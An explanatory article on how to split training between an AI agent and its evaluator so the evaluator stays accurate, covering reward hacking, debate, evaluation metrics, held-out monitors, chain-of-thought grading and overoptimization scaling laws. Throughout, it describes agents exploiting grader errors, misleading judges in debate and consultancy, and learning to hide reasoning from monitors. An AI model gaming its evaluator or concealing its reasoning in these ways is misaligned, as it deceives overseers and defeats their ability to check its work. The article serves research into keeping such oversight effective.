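# How to divide training between an AI agent and its evaluator so that the evaluator stays effective

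## The agent, the evaluator and the ways training can reach each of them

Developers train many AI systems by letting them attempt a task, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the systems to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training takes far more attempts than people could read, so a second system, the evaluator, usually supplies the scores. The system that does the task is the agent (many papers call it the policy or the generator). The agent and the evaluator are often both neural networks, and a developer can train either or both, or add a third network.

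The choice matters because evaluators make mistakes. An agent that trains on an evaluator's verdicts may get better at the task, or at producing outputs that the evaluator wrongly approves. The outcome depends partly on how accurate the evaluator was at the start and what training each system receives afterwards.

### The training loop

For example, the agent may be a language model that writes solutions to mathematics problems, and the evaluator a second model that grades them. In each round of training, the agent writes a solution, called the output. The evaluator reads the problem and the solution and gives a verdict, which a program converts into a number, the reward. An algorithm then slightly changes the agent's parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more probable and outputs with a low reward become less probable. This change is called the update.

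Two recent systems fit this description closely, but their graders differ. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a general-purpose language model as the grader and ask it only whether the final answer is right. They sample its verdict eight times for each solution and use the share of favourable verdicts as the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a grader for whole proofs. It writes out the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are small errors or omitted details, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw.

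A common algorithm called group relative policy optimization updates the agent by comparing several of its solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four proofs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the first proof gets a weight of about +1.4, the last about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Training then makes the first proof more probable and the last one less probable. If the grader gave all four the same score, the agent would learn nothing from the rewards on that problem, however much the proofs differed in quality.

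In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the scores the evaluator gives its attempts and has no model answer to copy. It also has no direct access to the ground truth, the real quality of its work. When the evaluator scores a wrong proof above a right one, the training update favours the wrong proof as strongly as it would have favoured the right one if the scores had been reversed.

### Human preferences, AI judges and verifiers

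A person could do the grading, and in early work people did supply the judgments, but they didn't score everything the agent did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and video games, where an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They considered it prohibitively expensive for people to score all of that experience, so they asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the comparisons. The reward model then scored everything the agent did. While the agent trained, new clips of its behavior went to the human raters, the reward model was fitted to their comparisons, and its updated parameters were used in the agent's training.

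Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36). For every pair, training minimises the loss

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response that the labeler preferred, y₂ the other response, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model of this kind learns what people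 approve of. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this can differ from what benefits them, since people sometimes approve of things that are bad.

Human labels are still costly, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that developers often gather them offline, apart from the training run. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model called a judge takes the labeler's place, reading each output and giving a verdict. The judge is cheap enough to grade every output while training runs. But the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

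A verifier decides whether a solution is correct. The simplest verifiers are ordinary programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer or run tests on code. A confident tone has no effect on these programs, but they check only something narrow, and sometimes they get it wrong. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based checkers for mathematics that seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one because it is in an unexpected format. Shao and colleagues point out that a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning or luck, and that a theorem to be proved may have no final answer to compare. For proofs in ordinary language, they therefore need a trained model as the verifier, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a judge.

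### Reward hacking and the penalty for drift

Each of these evaluators gives a score that stands in for real quality. Wang and colleagues call the difference q(x, y) − r(x, y) the proxy gap, where q is the real quality of output y on problem x and r is the reward. The gap does little harm while it is small or roughly the same for all outputs. Reward hacking begins when training shifts the agent towards outputs whose reward is high but whose quality is not, so that the reward rises while real quality stays level or falls.

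An agent can learn to exploit its evaluator without intending to cheat. Suppose the proof grader tends to accept a missing step when the text describes it as obvious. Early in training, the agent writes a few such proofs by chance. They score better than proofs that leave the gap in plain view, so the update makes them a little more common. After enough rounds, most proofs may describe a missing step as obvious and receive excellent grades. Sampling the grader eight times and averaging the verdicts does not help much here, because averaging reduces random differences between verdicts but not an error that all eight share.

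Training also tends to lead the agent to outputs on which the evaluator is least reliable. A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data. Casper and colleagues observe that optimisation moves the agent away from that data, towards outputs whose scores are typically inaccurate.

The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues subtract it from the reward, so that the agent trains to maximise

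r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current agent gives to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made some response 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and the response must earn 3β in extra reward to pay for the change. Averaged over the agent's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

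The penalty depends only on how far the agent has moved, so it is the same for a change that improves the proofs and an equally large change that exploits the grader. Wang and colleagues stress that some exploits need only a small change. In the algorithm of Hong and colleagues, the distance is measured from the agent as it was at the start of the current iteration, so the penalty restrains each step but doesn't limit how far the agent can move over many steps.

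### Four ways to divide the updates

The KL penalty slows the agent down and does nothing to the evaluator. A developer can also change which systems the updates reach.

| Arrangement | What training updates | On what data | Who could gain an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent learns | The agent; the evaluator stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change | The agent's own outputs, with the frozen evaluator's scores | The agent, because its outputs change while the evaluator's errors stay where they are |
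| Both learn (joint training) | The agent and the evaluator, in turn or side by side | For the agent, the evaluator's scores; for the evaluator, labels or comparisons that draw on the agent's recent outputs | Either: the evaluator can lose the errors that the agent exploits, but the agent's outputs affect which errors come up for correction |
| The evaluator gets extra training of its own | The evaluator, in addition to whatever training the agent receives | Evaluator-only signals, such as expert grades or checks on the evaluator's reasoning | The evaluator, provided that the extra data resembles what the agent now writes |
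| A critic learns while the judge stays frozen | The agent and a critic, a model that argues about the flaws in an output | For the agent, the judge's verdict; for the critic, the same verdict reversed | The judge, if accurate criticism is the surest way to win; otherwise whichever debater exploits the judge's weaknesses better |

The single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues is a pure case of the first arrangement, because their judge is never updated. They chose a judge that is smaller and less capable than the agent to imitate a future in which an older model grades a newer and stronger one.

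In practice, developers often freeze an evaluator only temporarily. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can gather new comparisons on the current best agent, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new agent. The shorter these rounds are, the more the procedure resembles joint training. Christiano and colleagues train the agent and the reward model side by side, so their scheme already belongs in the second row.

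In joint training, the evaluator's labels need not come from human raters. Hong and colleagues update a reward model at every training step on pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, with a loss that pushes their scores apart. The right solution is one that the agent wrote and a rule-based checker accepted. An assistant model produces the wrong one by rewriting the right one so that it ends in a wrong answer. The labels therefore come from the checker and the assistant model. The pairs do not include the agent's own mistakes, even those that the reward model scored too highly.

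For the third arrangement, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to grade a sample of proofs and trained the verifier to match them. If an expert gives a proof the score s and the verifier gives s′, the verifier earns 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format. A verifier that gives full marks to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5. The experts' grades never directly reward the agent, but they still influence it, because the agent starts each round from a copy of the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, the verifier in turn starts from a model that combines the skills of writing and grading proofs. A signal used only to train the evaluator can therefore also affect the agent unless the two systems keep separate parameters.

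In the fourth arrangement, the judge's parameters stay fixed, but the text it reads changes. Kenton and colleagues have one player write a solution and another criticise it, and the judge reads both before it votes. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so a solver that wins six of the eight votes gets 0.75 and its critic gets 0.25. The same model plays both roles under different prompts and is trained on both. The hope, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, is that an opponent's argument gives a weaker judge information it would not have found in the answer alone. The argument could also mislead the judge, depending on what the critic learns to write.

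### The balance of power

The balance of power between an agent and its evaluator depends on which one steers the other. The evaluator steers the agent while its verdicts follow real quality and the agent changes to suit them, but the agent is steering if its outputs determine the verdicts regardless of quality. Which one steers depends on the evaluator's lead, which is the margin by which it can still tell good work from bad in the current agent's outputs. Size and general ability do not settle this, because finding the flaw in a proof can be easier than writing a sound one.

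The agent can come to steer the evaluator's verdicts by two routes. If the evaluator is frozen, the agent's outputs drift towards those the evaluator already misjudges, as with the proofs that call a missing step obvious. If the evaluator also learns, the agent can steer it through the training data as well. Casper and colleagues describe how the reward model shapes the agent while the agent determines the distribution of the data that train the reward model. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in that data, and features that it underrates disappear. For example, if the evaluator marks down sound geometric proofs, the agent stops writing them, and the mistake persists because labelers no longer see the proofs that would correct it. Fresh labels are then of limited use unless someone deliberately collects them on proofs that the agent no longer writes.

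The generative adversarial network, or GAN, introduced in 2014, is an older form of the same arrangement. One network, the generator, produces images or other data. A second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples, and the generator trains on the discriminator's judgments. Wang and colleagues describe methods that apply this setup to language models, with a reward model as the discriminator. GANs are notoriously hard to keep in balance, but their discriminator has a stock of real examples that the generator cannot influence. A grader of proofs has no such stock, so somebody has to supply expert grades or reference answers instead. A proposed scheme called an oversight league would reserve additional signals for the evaluator so that it stays ahead of the agent.

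## Measuring whether the evaluator still tells good work from bad

To keep the evaluator effective, a developer first has to check whether it can still tell the agent's good work from bad. Every training run already produces an average reward, but the developer can't determine this from that number alone.

The average reward rises when the agent does better work, but also when it exploits the evaluator's errors, when the problems get easier, or when an update has made the evaluator more lenient. A flat or falling reward is just as ambiguous if both systems are learning, because a stricter evaluator can hide the agent's progress. In the single-player runs of Kenton and colleagues, the reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell. They could see the fall because they had reference answers that they used only for measurement.

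### The gap on a labelled sample

The simplest measure is the share of the agent's solutions that the evaluator accepts minus the share that are right. The developer estimates it by drawing a random sample of recent solutions and establishing which are right. If the evaluator accepted 89 solutions out of 100 and only 55 are right, the gap is 34 percentage points.

The sample of solutions has to come from the current agent. If a frozen evaluator grades the same old solutions every week, its results will stay the same apart from random variation, however much the agent has changed. It is also better to use problems the agent has not trained on, since it can memorise answers. Kenton and colleagues set aside half of their problems for this purpose.

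Small samples limit what a developer can conclude. If 40 solutions in a sample of 100 are wrong and the evaluator accepts 10 of them, the estimated rate of wrong acceptances is 25%, with a standard error of about 7 points. A rise to 30% in a later sample could easily be due to chance, but a rise to 78% could not. The labels that mark solutions as right or wrong must also come from a more reliable source than the evaluator, because experts who miss the same errors will agree with its mistakes.

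Even with good labels, the average gap can hide errors that cancel out. An evaluator that wrongly accepts ten solutions and wrongly rejects ten others has an average gap of zero, so the developer has to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

For an evaluator that accepts or rejects, every verdict falls into one of four groups. The evaluator accepts a right solution (a true positive, TP), rejects a right one (a false negative, FN), rejects a wrong one (a true negative, TN) or accepts a wrong one (a false positive, FP). The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines the four counts into one number:

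MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

It equals 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The following invented figures describe 100 solutions from an agent early in training and 100 from the same agent later.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 50 | 54 |
| Right solutions rejected | 10 | 1 |
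| Wrong solutions rejected | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 | 35 |
| All solutions accepted | 60 | 89 |
| All solutions that are right | 60 | 55 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Before, the top of the fraction is 50 × 30 − 10 × 10 = 1,400 and the bottom is √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 2,400, which gives 0.58. After, the top is 54 × 10 − 35 × 1 = 505 and the bottom is √(89 × 55 × 45 × 11), or about 1,557, which gives 0.32. The agent solved five fewer problems, and the evaluator lost much of its ability to tell good solutions from bad. Someone who watched only the reward would have seen acceptances rise from 60 to 89 and might have concluded that training was going well.

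The MCC falls mainly because the evaluator now accepts most wrong solutions. The MCC combines two differences and, when both are positive, equals the square root of their product. The first is the acceptance rate for right solutions minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which drops from 58 points (83% − 25%) to 20 (98% − 78%). The second is the share of right solutions among those accepted minus the share among those rejected, which drops only from 58 points to 52. The evaluator's rejections are still informative in this example, since ten of the eleven solutions it rejects are wrong, but it now rejects very few.

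Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking, partly because MCC reacts to errors in both directions. It falls when an agent gets wrong solutions accepted, and also when a critic persuades the judge to reject right ones, even though the agent's reward then goes down. They also chose MCC because an imbalance between right and wrong solutions affects it less than plain accuracy. For example, if 90 of 100 solutions are right and an evaluator accepts 89 of those along with 9 of the 10 wrong ones, its verdicts are correct 90% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.19.

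The MCC still depends somewhat on the mix of right and wrong solutions. Suppose the evaluator from the "before" column keeps accepting 83% of right solutions and 25% of wrong ones while the agent improves until 95% of its solutions are right. The MCC then falls to 0.32, the same value as in the "after" column. A developer who saw only the MCC could mistake this improvement for reward hacking, so any report should also give the two acceptance rates and the agent's real accuracy. If accuracy is falling from a high level along with the MCC, as in the later part of the single-player runs, improvement cannot explain the drop in the MCC.

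Pooling many problems can also make an evaluator look more useful for training than it is. Imagine one that accepts every solution to an easy problem and rejects every solution to a hard one. If the agent gets 90% of the easy problems right and 10% of the hard ones, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, the evaluator's MCC is a high 0.8. But it gives the same verdict to all solutions to the same problem, so an algorithm that compares solutions within a problem, such as group relative policy optimization, would learn nothing from it. For this kind of training, the developer should also check how often the evaluator gives the higher score to the better of two solutions to the same problem. This check also works for evaluators that give graded scores, whereas the MCC requires a cut-off between acceptance and rejection.

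### Win rates between early and late checkpoints

When both systems are learning, the developer may also want to know which has gained on the other. The developer can save a copy of each network's parameters, called a checkpoint, early and late in training, then run all four pairings of agent and evaluator on the same problems and record how often the agent wins, meaning the evaluator accepts its solution.

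An agent from late in training may win more often because its work is better, so it makes sense to count its wins with right solutions separately from its wins with wrong ones. Each figure in this invented table is the share of the agent's wrong solutions that the evaluator accepts.

| | Early evaluator | Late evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 25% | 15% |
| Late agent | 78% | 30% |

Ordinary monitoring of the run covers only the pairings in which both systems are at the same stage. There the rate has moved from 25% to 30%, as if little had happened. The other two pairings reveal a good deal of movement on both sides. Against the early evaluator, the late agent gets 78% of its wrong solutions accepted, so it has learned to exploit that evaluator's errors. The evaluator's own updates have removed most of the advantage, and the developer now knows roughly what would have happened without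 them. (Only roughly, because an agent that had trained against a frozen evaluator throughout would have produced different outputs.)

Pairing the early agent with the late evaluator tests for forgetting. The 15% figure shows that the evaluator has also become better at catching the old mistakes. If the figure were 40%, training on recent outputs would have made the evaluator somewhat worse at judging earlier ones, and the agent could benefit from going back to them. A developer who tested only the newest pair would not notice the problem until the agent did so.

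A table like this needs a second table for right solutions, since an evaluator that rejects everything would score a perfect 0% in every cell. If the evaluator is frozen, the table has only one column, which compares the agent's checkpoints under the same evaluator. In a debate with a frozen judge, the developer can have early and late critics argue against the same solutions. A late critic that wins more often against wrong solutions has learned to expose errors or to argue more persuasively about them. If it also wins more often against right solutions, it has learned to mislead the judge. With many checkpoints, the developer can use the results to rate them with a system such as Elo, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

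### The agent score difference

The measures described so far depend on the mistakes the agent makes. If the agent nearly always answers honestly, the sample contains few attempts to mislead the evaluator, and the developer learns little about how well the evaluator would catch them.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, get round this by telling the agent which side to take. (Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback to AI systems that may be more capable than whoever supervises them.) They start from a yes-or-no question with a known answer. The agent argues once for the true answer and once, in a separate run, for the false one, and after each run the judge states how probable it finds the answers. The agent score difference is

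ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that one. Suppose the judge puts the true answer at 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer at 0.6 after hearing the case for that one. The difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means that an agent would earn more by telling the truth, and a negative one that it would earn more by lying. For the actual calculations, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version built on squared errors (Brier scores), since the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero.

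Earlier experiments on debate mostly reported the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would be right equally often. But the agent score difference would be log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the agent would score the same whether it argued for the correct answer or a wrong one.

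They then compared several procedures on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini. The agents came from three stronger models, and some of them had a calculator that the judge lacked. In the procedure they call Propaganda, which imitates RLHF, the judge reads one argument for one side. In Consultancy, the judge can also exchange messages with the agent. In Debate, a second agent argues the opposite side. The baseline was a judge that answered without help from any agent.

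Debate had the largest agent score difference. Propaganda did no better than the unaided judge, and Consultancy did worse than both. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, because agents scored consistently well in Consultancy whichever side they argued for. Letting an evaluator question the agent may therefore give the agent more chances to mislead it. The number of turns made no significant difference in debate, but the problems were simple and may not have needed long arguments.

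The benchmark also compares the difference with the agents' capability, which it measures by expected agent score, the average score an agent earns given how often it argues for each side. In Debate and Propaganda, agents with higher expected scores tended to have larger differences, so the more persuasive agents had more to gain from honesty. Consultancy showed no such trend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues see the Debate result as a hopeful sign for stronger models but stress that it guarantees nothing about superhuman ones.

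The main weakness of these tests is that the models were prompted to defend false answers and had no practice against this particular judge. Reinforcement learning could give an agent a great deal of practice, and the agent may learn deceptions that no prompted model would try. A good result at the start therefore probably overstates how well the judge will perform later in training, so it is worth repeating the measurement with later checkpoints of the agent. Results from one judge and 100 questions are also weak evidence for ranking the procedures in general.

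### Keeping a check out of training

Labels and repeated test runs cost money, so developers also want a cheaper check that can run continuously. They can use a held-out evaluator, which grades the agent's work as the main evaluator does, but they never use its verdicts to update the agent. If the main evaluator's scores rise and the held-out evaluator's do not, the developer has reason to inspect the outputs by hand.

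This works only if the two evaluators make different mistakes. A second copy of the same judge with a slightly different prompt will probably accept most of the wrong solutions that the first accepts. The developer can test for this directly with the labelled sample. In the invented example above, the main evaluator accepted 35 wrong solutions, and the developer can count how many of those the held-out evaluator rejects.

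The reason for keeping its verdicts out of the reward is clearest for whole training runs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of runs produce a bad agent. A check at the end catches 90% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, and the developer discards every run that fails. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 of the 200 bad ones and 720 of the 800 good ones pass, so 2.7% of the runs that pass are bad (20/740).

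Now suppose the developer adds the check's verdict to the reward, and the agents learn to satisfy it. If the catch rate falls to 50% and nothing else changes, 100 bad agents pass along with the 720 good ones, so 12.2% of passing agents (100/820) are bad. More agents pass than before, and the developer's risk of deploying a bad one is more than four times as high.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes this argument about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. In his example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that it is aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects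 the chance to stay near 10%. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a misaligned neighbour with similar parameters that passes, so a small change can satisfy the penalty without making the model more aligned. He grants that this estimate is a judgment about how training behaves and does not follow from the arithmetic.

He imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation. The test is the same, but it is good evidence only if the candidates have not prepared for it.

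Selection is not perfectly safe either. MacDermott acknowledges that developers seldom try ideas at random. They choose each attempt based on how earlier ones scored, so they can overfit to the check, although in ordinary machine learning this has been far less of a problem than overfitting to the training objective. One reader of the post pointed out that the ideas may not be independent, since alignment may be easy, in which case many of them work, or hard, in which case almost none do. This matters when a developer keeps trying until an agent passes. If a training method produces only bad agents and the check misses 10% of them at random, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who discards failed runs should therefore count them, and treat a long series of failures as evidence against both the method and the run that finally passes.

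A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of a good agent, given a pass = [ P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad) ] × odds of a good agent before the check

Training against the check usually lowers the fraction in brackets, but it can also raise the odds on the right by making good agents more common. The developer is better off whenever the second effect is larger. In the invented example, if training against the check lowered the catch rate from 90% to 50% but also reduced the share of bad runs from 20% to about 4.8%, 2.7% of the passing runs would still be bad. The reply argues that such gains are most plausible early in training, when the agent is too weak to evade the check and its values may still be easy to change.

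The choice also depends on cost. With MacDermott's figures, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs five or six complete runs on average to get one that does. The reply notes that an organisation that can afford only one run may care most about the chance that this run produces a good agent. For developers who can afford several, it recommends using a good check to identify and drop bad training methods, rather than only discarding the models they produce.

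Neither argument shows how large the two effects are in practice. A developer with several independent checks could measure them by training against one, then seeing how often the bad behaviour still occurs and how well the other checks detect it. If the behaviour becomes much rarer and the other checks still detect it almost as well, there is a case for using that check in training and holding out the others. Without such evidence, it seems more prudent to hold out the best check, because a developer can start training against it later but cannot undo what an agent has already learned from it.

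An obvious objection to keeping a good check out of training is that the check then adds less value. A commenter raised this in the discussion of *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay by a co-founder of Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. The essay proposes training specialised models to help people oversee other models. The commenter worried that a subject model, as it grew more powerful, could learn to deceive an overseer that was superhuman at grading. The commenter thought that if developers used the overseer only for audits, the subject would learn less about it and have a harder time deceiving it.

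The objection is partly right, because a check that never leads to action is useless. But developers can act on a held-out evaluator's results in many ways without including them in the reward. The same discussion mentions using such tools to find and repair flaws in training environments, and to trace bad behaviour to the data that caused it. A developer can also stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint. The essay's author, who agreed with most of the concern, added that reward-based training may not be the right way to align models in the long run, and that understanding better how training data affects behaviour could lead to other methods. These uses of the check all still let some information from it influence the next agent, so a developer who relies on them heavily will eventually need a fresh check.

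### OpenAI's rule for graders

Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the agent may learn to hide the signs that the monitor detects while continuing the behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can still help to produce it. OpenAI, however, has chosen to keep its graders away from the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch, and a grader that penalised such sentences might teach the model to leave them out.

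OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. The graders then reward or penalise what the model produces, and a separate monitor can read the reasoning without affecting the reward.

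Developers can break a guideline of this kind by accident, as OpenAI did. The company already had a policy against grading chains of thought directly, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had scored them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system discovered the error. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. A developer who wants to keep a check out of training evidently needs records of what each grader has read.

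A check can also lose value when nobody trains against it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better could do more without writing their reasoning down, and that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect indicators, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

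## Training only the agent against a frozen evaluator

The simplest arrangement is to train the evaluator once and keep it fixed while the agent learns. The evaluator then cannot raise the reward by becoming more lenient, and scores from the first week remain comparable with scores from the last. The agent also cannot change the evaluator by influencing its training data. Freezing the evaluator saves money too, because the developer pays for labels and evaluator training only once.

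Training makes the agent's outputs less like those the developer used to train and test the evaluator, so the evaluator judges them less accurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference in accuracy a reward-model generalization gap.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The agent picked up the pattern and kept exploiting it, and the training run collapsed.

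### The overoptimization curves

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking real quality throughout a training run would have taken a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the resulting quality.

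They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. The agent's parameters don't change, but the responses that survive differ from the agent's ordinary ones, and the KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change the agent. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

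best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The gold reward R starts at zero, and a, b, α and β are constants that depend on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

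The best-of-n curve is easy to work through with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b = 2, which takes about 148 responses. A developer who generates 100,000 responses and keeps the evaluator's favourite gets a slightly lower gold reward than one who generates four. The evaluator's own score keeps rising, so the developer can't detect the decline from it. With a better evaluator, the peak is higher and takes more responses to reach. If b were half as large, the maximum gold reward would be 2.0, and reaching it would take about 24 million responses.

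Random error in the evaluator would not cause such a fall in quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if the evaluator's scores and real quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, best-of-n selection achieves ρ times the gain that a perfect evaluator would give. With ρ = 0.5, the developer gets half the gain, but sampling more responses still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

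The real score does not always fall. Reddy M and Karmakar tested short programs, which can be checked by running them. Their evaluator judged programs only by surface features, such as which operations appeared. With six possible operations, the real score of the selected program peaked near n = 512 and had dropped to 0.10 by n = 2,048, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger domain with about ten billion possible programs, the real score levelled off instead of falling, at least up to n = 4,096.

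### Evaluator size, data and agent size

Gao and colleagues also varied the evaluator and the agent. Larger evaluators gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every evaluator while β shrank as the evaluator grew, so a larger evaluator mainly reduced the damage from overoptimization.

Evaluators of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

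More surprisingly, agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger agent started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation. The gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a larger agent to exploit a small evaluator faster. But the paper tested only two agent sizes, and it warns that its agents were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, so its curves may not hold for agents that can.

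The gold model is also only a stand-in. It resembles the smaller evaluators in architecture, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment cannot detect a difference between what raters prefer and what is good for them.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the agent directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results of these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward, although another simple curve fitted about as well. The paper also reports that win rates can start to decline before the agent has gone through its training data once.

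Some methods select among an agent's outputs without retraining it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that real performance under these methods often has to rise and then fall, and an algorithm for finding when to stop.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better on validation tests than versions that give only the score. However, this advantage shrank and often reversed once an agent trained against them. A developer who chooses a frozen evaluator by its score on a fixed test may therefore choose the wrong one.

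Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their model the gain in real quality cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons that trained the evaluator, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, further optimisation can still pay. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, and the developer risks overoptimization.

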